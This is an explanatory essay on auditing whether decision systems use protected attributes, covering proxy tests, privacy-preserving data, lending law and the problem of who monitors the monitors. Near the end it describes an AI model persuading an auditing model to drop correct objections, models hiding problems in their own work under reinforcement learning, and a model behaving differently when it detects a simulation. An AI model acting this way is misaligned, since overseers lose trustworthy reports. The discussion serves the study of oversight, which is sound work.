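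If an auditor changes only the variable and even one decision changes, she has shown that the system responds to it. If no decision changes, she has shown only that the system doesn't respond in the cases she tried. A lender might use ethnicity only to settle applications very close to the cut-off, and a few hundred random applications might include none of these. If the system's answers vary from run to run, as a language model's often do, she has to run each version of an application many times and compare how often each decision comes up.

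A model that doesn't take Z as an input automatically passes a test that changes only Z. The auditor can make the test stricter by also changing whatever Z affects, such as an applicant's school, but then she needs a causal graph, and if the graph is missing an arrow, the test will miss the model's response through that path. Text poses a related problem, because changing the stated nationality on a loan application leaves the applicant's name and phrasing unchanged.

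### Refitting with Z

The auditor looks for proxy effects by restoring Z to the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the weights on the allowed variables change. The invented lender shows why she needs this test as well as the flip test. Its model, trained without the group column, uses only postcode type. Changing any applicant's group leaves the prediction unchanged, so the model always passes the flip test.

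| Model | Weight on postcode type | Weight on group |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's model | 0.16 | None |
| Refitted with the group column | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Postcode's weight falls by 0.06, which is the proxy effect. The model passes the flip test and fails this one.

Real data would make the auditor's estimate of the proxy effect less precise. If she had records of 10,000 borrowers, showing only who defaulted, her estimate would typically be off by about 0.006 due to chance. With 100 borrowers, the typical error would be about 0.06, as large as the effect. A small lender may therefore be unable to tell whether its model has a proxy effect.

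A change in the weights can also have a harmless cause. Tschantz imagines a learning procedure that can reach its required accuracy with either of two unrelated variables. It uses the one that is easier to use unless that variable is banned, in which case it switches to the other, even though the other carries no information about the banned one. The auditor should therefore also check that the variable whose weight changed is associated with Z.

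An auditor can also make the opposite error and miss a proxy. Tschantz describes procedures such as ridge regression, which penalises large weights and tends to use every allowed input that correlates with the outcome. Such a procedure keeps the proxy in the model whether or not Z is available, so an auditor who only checks whether the proxy drops out will find nothing wrong. The penalty may also leave some of Z's weight on the proxy after the refit, which makes the proxy effect look smaller than it is.

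A neural network has no single weight for each input, so the auditor has to compare predictions. She can refit the model with Z as an input, average its predictions over Z, and measure how far the original predictions are from those averages. In the lending example, they differ by 0.03 for every applicant. Whether she compares weights or predictions, she needs the training data and the training procedure, so she can't run the test on a lending rule that somebody wrote by hand.

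### Searching for hidden proxies

Datta and colleagues use imaginary banks to show what an auditor can miss by looking only at inputs and outputs. One bank lends to people from mostly white zip codes, which amounts to using race. A second lends to people from one mostly white and one mostly Black zip code, so its criterion has nothing to do with race. Anyone could recover applicants' race from the second bank's data, but the bank doesn't use race in its decisions.

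Another bank favours applicants from white areas, but disguises this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would be less likely to accept. In an invented version of this case, half the applicants live in white areas and half in other areas, and half of the applicants in each kind of area show high interest.

| Applicant's zip code | Interest in a loan | Offer |
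|---|---|---|
| Mostly white | High | Yes |
| Mostly white | Low | No |
| Mostly Black | High | No |
| Mostly Black | Low | Yes |

Race is not an input, so the rule passes the flip test. Half the applicants from each kind of area get an offer, so comparing offer rates shows no disparity either. But among the applicants who really want a loan, only those from white areas get one.

To catch this, the auditor has to read the program. One step works out whether the zip code is mostly white, and a later step combines the answer with the applicant's interest. Datta and colleagues say that a program makes *proxy use* of Z if one of its intermediate computations is strongly associated with Z and influences the output. To measure influence, the auditor replaces the step's result with the result for another applicant picked at random, and counts how often the decision changes. In the table, the decision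 changes half the time.

The step and race each have to predict the other. The second bank's criterion doesn't meet this requirement because knowing an applicant's race doesn't help predict whether she lives in one of the two chosen zip codes. Without the requirement, almost any trained model would fail the test, since a large enough set of inputs will usually predict any protected attribute.

Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on what a program computes, ignoring how it is written, can satisfy a set of conditions they consider natural for proxy use. Their own definition therefore refers to the steps in the program's text. The drawback is that it can classify two programs differently even when they make identical decisions, because their programmers wrote them differently.

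Datta and colleagues leave the decision about whether a proxy is acceptable to human judgement, which they represent as a separate "oracle" that approves or rejects each use the search finds. They note that American law doesn't treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies, even when they are highly correlated with race. After a person rejects a use, a repair algorithm can remove it from the model. The researchers tried both the search and the repair on several social datasets.

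### Proxies in linear models

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the search because the original was too expensive to run on large models and did not cover numerical predictions. A linear model also has no natural steps, since one can add up its terms in any order. They therefore search all its *components*. If the model is Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, a component is

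P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

The fractions matter because seven tenths of one term plus the whole of another may track Z more closely than either term alone, or than their sum. Two numbers describe each component:

association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) · Var(Z))

influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ).

The auditor sets thresholds for association and influence, and a component that reaches both is a proxy. Finding the most influential component above the association threshold is an optimisation problem that can be too hard to solve exactly. An approximate version is fast and can establish that a model contains no proxy, but it sometimes gives false positives.

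Suppose a model adds 0.10 to a person's score for living in postcode type 1 and subtracts 0.10 for holding a certain store card. As before, 80 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 0 live in postcode type 1. The same percentages hold the card, and within each group card holding is independent of postcode type. The two terms cancel on average, so both groups have the same average score and the score is uncorrelated with group. But the postcode term by itself has an association of 0.36 and an influence of about 0.78. A member of group 1 who lives in postcode type 1 and has no card receives the full 0.10 penalty for her address, with nothing to offset it.

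Equal average scores across groups do not rule out a proxy. Yeom and colleagues illustrate this with a racially discriminatory policing model that someone "repairs" by arbitrarily lowering the scores of some members of the disadvantaged race until the averages match, which does nothing for the other members. The search does always detect a difference in averages, because the model's whole output then has some association with Z.

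They tested the method on two law-enforcement datasets with differing amounts of racial disparity in the predictions. The search was quick and, by their account, accurately identified the most problematic parts of the models. They also let the auditor exempt one input that she considers justified. In one dataset, the strongest proxy was much weaker after they exempted an input, which suggests that the proxy use came largely from that variable. People could then argue about whether the police should use that variable, which is easier than arguing about the whole model.

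The search can't separate a variable's legitimate weight from its proxy effect. In the lending example, the postcode term has an association of 0.36 and an influence of 1 both when its weight is 0.16 and after averaging cuts the weight to 0.10. The values stay the same because both measures depend only on proportions and postcode is the model's only input. An auditor can use the search to find suspicious combinations and the refit to measure how much of their weight comes from Z.

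### Training a fresh probe

If the designer has tried to remove Z from a model's internal representation, the auditor trains a new probe to predict Z from the result, as Elazar and Goldberg did. If the probe does reliably better than the best constant guess on cases that were not used to train it or the removal method, some information about Z remains. The auditor should try both linear and nonlinear probes and, if Z is related to the outcome, test them separately within each group of cases that share an outcome.

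A probe that recovers race from a model's representation doesn't prove that the model uses race. A probe would recover race from the second imaginary bank's zip codes, although that bank's decisions have nothing to do with race. To find out whether a model uses the information, the auditor has to intervene. She can alter the part of the representation that the probe relies on, leave the rest alone as far as possible, and see whether the decisions change. A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive, because a larger classifier or one trained on more data might succeed.

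### Testing for control and selection

Z stays fixed in the tests so far. To test whether the system controls Z, the auditor puts it in an environment where it can change Z, such as a simulation with users whose opinions shift, and compares the change in Z with the change under a baseline policy. For a recommender, the baseline could be showing random posts.

Extra movement alone doesn't prove control, because it could be a by-product of serving posts that users like. The auditor can separate the two by training the recommender in two simulations that differ only in whether it can gain by changing Z. In the earlier invented example, inflammatory posts get more clicks than calm ones only because they agitate users. Posts can agitate users in the first simulation, but in the second, users stay calm whatever they see. A recommender with a control incentive will learn to show inflammatory posts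 in the first and calm posts in the second, while one with a working path-specific objective that takes calm users as its default will show calm posts in both.

The auditor has to train a fresh copy in each simulation, because a finished recommender would carry its learned behavior from one to the other. She is therefore testing the training method more than the particular model the company uses. The test also misses any means of influence the simulation leaves out, and any change too slow to appear before the simulation ends. A capable model might detect that it is in a simulation and behave differently there.

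An auditor can check for selection by applying the flip test to the choice of model, even though selection leaves no detectable mark on the finished model. She shuffles the monitor's readings among the saved candidates and runs the selection rule again. If the rule picks a different model, the choice depended on the readings. If people made the choice, she can only check who had seen the readings and when.

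### Which tests need data on Z

Apart from the flip test, all of these need measurements of Z or a simulation of it.

| Test | Data on Z | Access to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, with Z as an input | None | Permission to run it |
| Refit | Z for each case in the training data | Training data and procedure |
| Proxy search | Z for a sample of cases | Code or weights |
| Fresh probe | Z for a sample of cases | Internal representation |
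| Control | Z over time, real or simulated | Permission to run it and train new copies |
| Selection | The monitor's readings | Saved candidates and the selection rule |

A lender that has never recorded ethnicity can run only the flip test, which its model will pass automatically. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) describes this problem for American credit card companies, which may not ask applicants their race but must show that their decisions don't discriminate. When married couples complained on Twitter that the Apple Card gave husbands and wives very different credit limits, Apple would have had to use proxies for gender to check its model for bias.

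Guessing Z is a poor substitute for recording it. Mozannar and colleagues cite research showing that proxies can understate discrimination. Proxies can also exaggerate it, as in the lending example, where guessing group from postcode type is right 80 per cent of the time. If the lender approves everyone in postcode type 0 and nobody else, the approval rates calculated from the guesses are 100 per cent for group 0 and zero for group 1, when the true rates are 80 and 20 per cent. The refit test becomes useless, because the guessed group duplicates the postcode column.

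### Holding the data safely

One way to make Z available for testing but not for decisions is to give it to a custodian, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor. The developer sends the custodian predictions and gets back only the test results. For the refit, the custodian also needs the training data and the skill to train models. Applicants have to trust the custodian with all their data, and a single breach would expose every applicant. Even accurate results can reveal an applicant's Z if the developer may make requests without limit. For example, it could request group 1's share among 100 applicants and then among the same 100 plus one more, and work out whether the added applicant belongs to group 1.

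Encryption removes the need to trust any one party. According to Mozannar and colleagues, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) were the first to propose training a fair predictor without disclosing anyone's protected attributes, using secure multi-party computation. This method splits each secret into pieces that reveal nothing separately. Suppose an applicant in group 1 gives the lender the random number 638 and the regulator 363. The sum is 1001, and by agreement they ignore the thousands, which leaves 1. To count the members of group 1 among up to 999 approved applicants, the lender and the regulator each add up their own numbers for those applicants and combine only the totals. Training a model takes more complex exchanges of the same kind.

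This protects the inputs to the calculation but not its result. Mozannar and colleagues report that later researchers pointed out the finished predictor could still leak information about individuals. If the lender has approved only one person, the count alone reveals her group.

Applicants can also protect themselves by adding noise before they hand over their data. In *randomised response*, each applicant secretly tosses a coin. On heads she reports her true group, and on tails she tosses again and lets the second coin choose the answer. Three quarters of the answers are then true, but nobody can be sure about any particular one. The method satisfies local differential privacy, which requires that, for every possible answer z and every two groups a and a′,

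P(report z | group a) / P(report z | group a′) ≤ e^ε.

Here the ratio is at most 0.75/0.25 = 3. A smaller ε gives people more protection and the auditor noisier data.

An auditor who treats the noisy answers as true will underestimate discrimination. If the lender approves 80 per cent of group 0 and 20 per cent of group 1, the approval rate among those who report group 0 is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 per cent. Among those who report group 1 it is 35 per cent, so the auditor measures a gap of 30 points instead of 60. She knows how the coins work, so she can reverse the calculation to recover the true rates, but she needs nearly six times as many records for the same precision. Mozannar and colleagues derive such corrections for several measures of discrimination. The error bound they prove for one of them grows rapidly when some combination of group and outcome is rare, so the method works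 poorly for small minorities.

Uncorrected noise distorts the refit even more. With the noisy column, postcode's weight falls only from 0.16 to about 0.15, so an auditor who didn't correct for the noise would report a proxy effect of 0.01.

Mozannar and colleagues prove that, under several common definitions of equal treatment, a predictor that doesn't use the noisy answers about group membership treats the reported groups exactly equally if and only if it treats the true groups exactly equally. The guarantee fails for a predictor that takes those answers as an input, which can treat the reported groups equally while discriminating between the true ones.

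A lender could instead collect accurate data from applicants who are willing to disclose their group. Mozannar and colleagues extend their auditing method to this case. But these applicants may differ from those who don't disclose. If applicants who expect a refusal tend to leave the question blank, an audit of the rest may miss the worst treatment.

### The American rule for small-business loans

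In the United States, Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires some lenders to collect demographic data on small businesses that apply for loans, partly to help enforce fair lending law. The CFPB's *§ 1002.108 Firewall* bars anyone involved in deciding on an application from seeing the applicant's answers about whether women or minorities own the business, and about its principal owners' ethnicity, race and sex.

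The exception is wide. If an employee's duties may require her to collect or use the answers, the lender can determine that she "should have access", provided it notifies the applicant. It may do this for all its loan officers at once, and it doesn't have to hire staff or change its systems to avoid doing so. The ban also covers only answers to these questions, so a loan officer who knows from a social acquaintance that a business is minority-owned may still decide on its application.

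The most important detail for automated lending is that the official commentary doesn't count people who design or program computer systems as involved in a decision, because they don't decide on particular applications. The rule therefore doesn't prevent the builder of a scoring model from seeing the demographic data, so she can test the model herself with a refit or a proxy search. But this also means the rule isn't a firewall around the model, and only Regulation B's general ban on considering race stops her from training it on that data.

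According to the CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking*, no lender has to comply with the rule until January 1, 2028. The original rule dates from March 2023 and a major revision from May 1, 2026. The revised rule, *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 eligible loans in each of two consecutive years, up from 100. A small business now means one with at most $1 million in annual revenue, down from $5 million. *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection Rule*, by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, notes that the agency chose not to remove or weaken the firewall, although it dropped questions about LGBTQI+ ownership.

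The revision makes the data less useful to outside auditors because lenders no longer have to report their prices or their reasons for refusing a loan. The CFPB says regulators generally don't judge a lender from such data alone, since the data leave out legitimate credit-risk factors. An outsider could compare approval rates between groups but could not refit the lender's model. Even a clear proxy effect might have no legal consequences unless the lawsuit over Regulation B's effects test succeeds.

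### The European permission to test for bias

European law allows developers to use sensitive data for testing but doesn't generally require them to collect it. The AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since July 27, moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. One reason given is that bias in tools that score applications for public permits or licences can cut some groups off from public services.

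The permission covers "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions. It could therefore apply to a recommender as well as a lender. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and for the newly covered organisations the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. Several further conditions apply:

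- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
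- Its records explain why it needed the data.

This permission bars other parties from accessing the data, which makes an outside custodian hard to use, so the separation usually has to be internal, as in the American rule. Article 4a doesn't specify whether a meaningless share of a secret, like the number 363 above, counts as the data themselves. The condition on anonymised data may lead developers to use noisier records, since they have to explain why such records would not be enough.

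The duty to delete the data makes repeated testing awkward. A lender that finds a proxy effect, corrects it and deletes the ethnicity column cannot repeat the refit when it retrains the model the following year. It would have to collect the data again and show again that it needed them.

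## Who checks the check: the audit regress and ways to end it

Every test of a firewall can go wrong. A refit needs accurate records of Z, a probe may be too weak to detect information that is present, and a lender's own compliance team may have little desire to find a problem. Someone could check the test, but that check can go wrong too.

### The argument and its three forms

The audit regress rests on four premises:

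1. Nobody should trust a firewall that no one has checked.
2. Any check can fail.
3. Nobody should trust a check that can fail until someone has checked it as well.
4. No check can vouch for itself, either directly or through other checks that depend on it.

Together, the premises imply that trusting a firewall takes an endless series of checks. Nobody can complete such a series, so nobody should trust a firewall. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting at least one premise.

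The regress takes three forms, because a check can fail in custody, accuracy or honesty. A compliance team that needs applicants' ethnicity to run a refit also needs its own firewall, to stop it from passing that column to the people who build the model. A probe that finds no trace of Z is reassuring only if someone has shown that it finds Z when Z is there. And an auditor who hopes for another contract from the lender has a reason to report good news.

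Solving one form of the regress can leave the others unsolved. Splitting the record of each applicant's group into individually meaningless shares largely solves the custody problem, because no single party then holds the data. But it doesn't improve a badly designed test or stop an auditor from hiding the result.

### What each extra monitor adds

Contrary to the third premise, a fallible check can be useful before anything else has confirmed it. Suppose a firewall fails 10 per cent of the time and a monitor misses 20 per cent of those failures. The monitor cuts the chance of an undetected failure from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, even if nobody checks the monitor itself.

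Further monitors help less, and how much less depends on whether they tend to miss the same failures. Let s be the probability that all the monitors fail together, for example because they rely on the same mislabelled data. With n monitors,

chance of an undetected failure = 0.10 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.2ⁿ].

| Number of monitors | Monitors fail independently (s = 0) | All fail together 5% of the time (s = 0.05) |
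|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.88% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.58% |
| Very many | Close to 0 | Close to 0.5% |

If the monitors fail independently, each one removes four fifths of the remaining risk. If they can fail together, the risk never falls below 0.5 per cent, and the third monitor already brings it most of the way down to that level.

A different kind of monitor can reduce the risk below this floor. Suppose a lender has two monitors that both run refits on the same ethnicity records, which leaves a risk of 0.88 per cent. A third refit would reduce the risk to 0.58 per cent. Instead, the lender could hire someone to read the model's code for steps that single out particular postcodes. If her mistakes were unrelated to errors in the records, she could miss half of all failures and still reduce the risk to 0.44 per cent, which is lower than any number of additional refits could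 achieve.

### Giving the monitor the profits

The arithmetic assumes that monitors do their best. Economists have studied how to ensure this, starting with Alchian and Demsetz (1972) on teams. Suppose two partners share their profits equally, and extra effort costs either of them $60 but raises profits by $100. Neither makes the effort, because each would get only $50 of the gain. They could hire a monitor to pay people directly for their effort, but the monitor might be lazy too.

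In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) describes Alchian and Demsetz's proposal to make the monitor the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. This gives the monitor a reason to catch shirkers, but Rahman objects that it also gives the monitor a reason to lie. If the monitor owes a worker $60 for effort that only the monitor can observe, he saves $60 by reporting that the worker shirked.

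The proposal fits firewalls even less well. A lender's owners already keep its profits, which may be higher if the model uses ethnicity. An auditor who shared in them would have the same reason to leave a proxy effect in place. Fines could reverse this incentive, but then someone outside the company would have to detect the violations.

### Guards who watch one another

Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes up a question from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. People enforce many rules fairly well, which would seem impossible if every guard needed another guard, so Hurwicz looked for places where the series of guards ends.

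The regress sometimes stops at a device, such as one that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by an unauthorised exit. It can also stop at a person whose ethics rule out corruption and who has enough power or standing to discourage corruption in others. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors" and thinks they exist, though they may be rare. Both answers reject the third premise, because people can reasonably trust the device or the intervenor without a further check.

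In other arrangements, the fourth premise fails because the series closes into a circle. Hurwicz imagines that guard A watches a treasure, B watches A, C watches B, and A also watches C. Elections create a larger circle, in which police officers guard citizens, officials supervise the police, and citizens can vote the officials out. Nobody in the circle has to be unusually honest. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials, many of them ambitious, set up a sting operation that led to arrests and helped their careers.

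Strulovici (2021) objects in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that a circle is vulnerable to collusion, because each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches him. For example, if B catches A stealing, A can promise to overlook C's faults as long as C overlooks B's silence.

Straight chains have a similar weakness. In Strulovici's model, each monitor can investigate the previous one at a cost, invent an accusation, or hide what he finds for a bribe. His target will pay up to the full fine to avoid exposure, so the reward for reporting has to be at least that large. But a large reward tempts the monitor to invent accusations, and only a larger fine will deter him. The next monitor's reward then has to match this larger fine.

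Suppose each monitor's successor always investigates honestly and catches 80 per cent of invented accusations. The fine must then be at least 1.25 times the reward to make inventing an accusation unprofitable. Rewards must therefore grow by at least a quarter at each step, and more than ninefold over ten steps. Strulovici proves that a chain with bounded rewards cannot sustain honest investigation when monitors care only about money, neighbours can collude and investigations sometimes fail. He takes this to show how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour.

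Rewards have to grow in this example because some invented accusations go undetected. If each successor caught 99 per cent of them, rewards would need to rise by only about 11 per cent over ten steps. An invented result is much easier to expose when the test can be repeated than when only one person saw the evidence, so an auditor who examines a lender's model should keep everything a second auditor would need to repeat the refit exactly.

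### Testing the monitor with planted violations

Rahman's own solution starts with an example in which Ann, a restaurant owner, hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting the money. If she pays the bonus for finding no mismatch, he can report that without counting too. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

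Ann can solve this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

Rahman then turns the idea into a contract between an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday $1 of effort, and checking costs Robinson the same. The contract works as follows:

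1. The owner secretly tells Friday to work, with probability μ, or to shirk.
2. Independently, with probability σ, she asks Robinson to check what Friday does.
3. If Robinson checks, he sees whether Friday worked. Otherwise he can only guess.
4. After a requested check, the owner pays Robinson 1/μ dollars if she told Friday to work and Robinson reports work. If she told Friday to shirk and Robinson reports shirking, she pays him 1/(1 − μ) dollars. A report that does not match her instruction earns him nothing.
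5. She pays Friday 1/σ dollars if she told him to work, asked for a check and received a report of work.

Suppose the owner tells Friday to work 90 per cent of the time. Robinson gets about $1.11 for correctly reporting work and $10 for correctly reporting shirking. If he checks, he earns 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10 = $2 on average, or $1 after the cost of his effort. If he always reports work without checking, he earns 0.9 × $1.11 = $1, and always reporting shirking also earns him $1, so he loses nothing by checking. Slightly higher payments would make checking the better choice. If the owner asks for a check a quarter of the time, Friday's $4 payment is worth $1 on average, which covers his effort.

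The owner cannot tell Friday to work every time, because Robinson could then report that Friday worked without checking, and Friday would have no reason to work. She can tell Friday to shirk as rarely as she likes, but she must pay Robinson more for catching it the rarer it is. If she does it once in 1,000 times, she has to pay him $1,000 for a correct report. Rahman acknowledges that such payments may be unrealistic.

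The contract still has to deal with the possibility that Robinson cuts corners. Suppose he finds an easier method of checking. If it changes the pattern of his reports in any situation, including the planted ones, the owner can design payments that make it unprofitable. Otherwise, the easier method catches shirking just as well, so she has no reason to object. The same reasoning applies to any further shortcut. As long as Robinson has a finite number of options, he must eventually reach a way of checking from which no undetectable shortcut is profitable. The published version of *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) describes the contract as one that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring.

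This solution rejects the fourth premise, because inspecting the item also tests the inspector. A regulator could test auditors this way by including models with a known proxy effect among those it sends for audit. An auditor who skipped the refit could not tell which models were planted. Since nobody would use the planted models to make loans, the test would not harm any applicants. Rahman points to similar practices in American airport security, where staff superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens, and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people who check images sometimes receive ones whose quality is already known.

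Collusion is a weakness here too. Friday could tell Robinson what the owner had told him, just as a lender could tell an auditor which models are its own. Strulovici notes that the owner and Friday could also collude. To avoid paying Bob, Ann might lie to him about whether she had taken money, unless she sealed a written record in an envelope before he counted. Rahman describes a version with two workers in which all the money passes between them and Robinson. The owner then gains nothing by lying, so nobody needs to monitor her.

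Planting violations is a better test of an auditor's diligence than of their knowledge. An auditor who catches every planted proxy effect may still miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant.

### Paying auditors when there is nothing to catch

Governments that pay for audits of AI companies have a version of Ann's problem. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. An auditor can invest in good tools, which leaves it 1 unit worse off, or save the money and detect nothing. The companies can tell good auditors from poor ones but the government cannot, and some companies behave safely only when they face a good auditor.

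The government could pay an auditor a bounty for each unsafe company it catches, or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from those later found to have missed unsafe behaviour. Bova calls the second scheme a "vigilant" incentive. The table shows an auditor's profit when the payment is 1.2 units and a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time. Companies compete in pairs, and an auditor that faces two unsafe companies keeps the vigilant payment only if it catches both.

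| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When companies adapt to the auditor, a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour rewards the poor auditor over the good one. The good auditor deters unsafe behaviour, so it has nothing to catch and loses the cost of its tools. Under the vigilant incentive, only the good auditor keeps its payment.

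Bova then lets auditors and companies imitate their more successful peers. With a bounty, auditors stop investing and companies stay unsafe. With the vigilant incentive, many auditors invest and companies become safer. But once companies are always safe, a poor auditor earns more than a good one, so auditors become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. Raising the payment makes this less likely but also keeps auditors policing companies whose work poses little risk.

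The government still has to find out which auditors missed something. This is easier than auditing if failures cause visible accidents, because the government can investigate afterward. A proxy effect in lending causes no accident, and an applicant who is refused a loan cannot see it. Planted violations could help by giving auditors something to catch even when every company behaves well, and by showing the government which auditors missed them.

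Real auditors have had similar trouble staying independent. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post from Strange Loop Canon, discusses a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where environmental auditors gave less reliable reports when the firms they inspected chose and paid them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) calls auditor independence a central institutional problem for AI audits. A lender that wants a credible audit should therefore let someone else choose the auditor, even if the lender pays.

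### Guarantees from structure

A designer can reject the first premise by giving people a reason to trust a firewall without testing its behaviour. A path-specific objective provides such a reason for a recommender, because the designer calculates the score in a way that removes the incentive to control users' opinions.

The designer still has to show that the real system matches the design. The causal graph may be missing an arrow, or a programmer may have used the wrong opinions in the calculation. A guarantee can also be true but too narrow. For example, linear erasure guarantees only that linear models can't recover the variable, but a neural network making the decision might still recover it.

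A structural guarantee can still leave auditors with an easier question. An auditor might only have to trace one calculation through the code to find out whether a recommender's score depends on users' changed opinions, whereas she would have to study many users over a long period to find out whether it manipulates them. Each further check then covers less than the one before, and the last may be simple enough for several people to inspect independently.

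### Proofs that anyone can verify

Cryptography offers a way to check a calculation without trusting the person who performed it. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose Alice wants to convince Carl, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours without revealing which is red. Carl hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be right only half the time and would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. The chance that Carl is fooled shrinks with each round because his coin tosses are independent, but it is hard to guarantee that a series of human auditors will be independent.

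A company can use the same principle to prove something about a secret model. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which hides them but stops the company from substituting different weights later. It then proves that a particular calculation on those weights gives the result it claims. An outsider can verify the proof without seeing the weights.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, built a system of this kind for neural networks, with a fairness test designed to suit zero-knowledge proofs, and report that it is practical to run. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *FairZK*, extended the approach to larger models by proving bounds on fairness. Their system can efficiently handle quantities such as the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a layer of a network can stretch the difference between two inputs. If a network has two layers with norms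 of 2 and 1.5, and nothing else in it stretches differences, then two applicants whose inputs differ by 0.1 will get outputs that differ by at most 0.1 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.3.

Zhang and Dong's system took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. It was much faster than an earlier scheme that proved the model's individual predictions. A model of that size is large for credit scoring but small compared with current language models.

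These proofs nearly refute the second premise, but only on whether the company did the calculation correctly. The company could still prove that one model is fair and use another to make decisions, unless it also proves that each decision came from the committed model. It might also prove the wrong kind of fairness. The invented lender that deleted the group column could prove that its model passes the flip test, which doesn't detect the proxy effect. A proof based on a refit would reveal the effect, but only if the ethnicity records were accurate, which cryptography can't verify. Verifiers also have to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proof.

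### When AI systems audit each other

Developers increasingly use AI systems as monitors, because people cannot read everything that other AI systems produce. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Anthropic has built agents that design evaluations and investigate new models, though the agents have many limitations. Some researchers want to go further and automate most research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

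Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher, points out that this plan is circular. AI systems capable enough to help substantially with safety could also disempower humanity, so developers would need to make considerable progress on alignment before they could use them safely. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is more optimistic because he thinks developers can start with the much easier task of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. But researchers interviewed for the article knew of no public benchmark for deciding when a model is trustworthy enough to do this work independently.

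AI monitors can fail in the same ways as human ones. If developers use current models to shape the next generation, the new models may inherit the old ones' blind spots. A model and its monitor could then make the same mistakes, as in the right-hand column of the table of layered monitors. Ten copies of one model would add little protection if they all missed the same failures. Reinforcement learning also discourages models from honestly reporting problems in their own work, because doing so would lower their reward, according to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research.

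Strange Loop Canon tested whether one AI system could talk another out of an accurate audit. It used 150 borderline cases about procurement, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures for new models. In each case, one model made a decision with some supporting evidence, but not enough to satisfy the policy. An auditing model gave a private verdict, and in most versions the first model could then respond before the auditor gave its final one.

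When the first model could not respond, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When the first model could respond, the auditor changed a correct objection into an approval in 12 per cent of cases without receiving new evidence. It often still mentioned the problem as a caveat. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced the rate to 4 per cent. The remaining failures all concerned disclosures about models, especially when the first model could see the auditor's full reasoning and respond to the exact point in doubt.

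This experiment was small and has not been peer reviewed. A true failure rate of 12 per cent would produce no failures in 25 cases about 4 per cent of the time, so luck could explain the difference, though this is unlikely. The result still suggests a precaution. Strange Loop Canon proposes that an auditor should withdraw an objection only if it receives evidence that answers the objection, or if it explains why the requirement no longer applies. The post acknowledges that this rule would also block some legitimate clarifications, since a better explanation of the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind.

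### When to stop checking

A developer can stop when another check would cost more than the loss it would prevent. Let u be the chance of an undetected failure without the check and u′ the chance with it. If an undetected failure causes a loss L and the check costs c, the check is worthwhile when

(u − u′) · L > c.

This rule rejects the third premise. A fallible check needs another check only if the other one is worth its cost.

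Suppose an undetected failure would cost the invented lender and its applicants a total of $10 million, each check costs $20,000, and the lender can cheaply repair any failure it finds. As in the earlier example, the monitors all fail at once 5 per cent of the time. The lender can also hire the code reader, who misses half of all failures but does not share the monitors' blind spots.

| Checks | Undetected failures | Expected loss | Cost of checks | Total |
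|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monitors | 0.88% | $88,000 | $40,000 | $128,000 |
| Three monitors | 0.58% | $57,600 | $60,000 | $117,600 |
| Four monitors | 0.52% | $51,500 | $80,000 | $131,500 |
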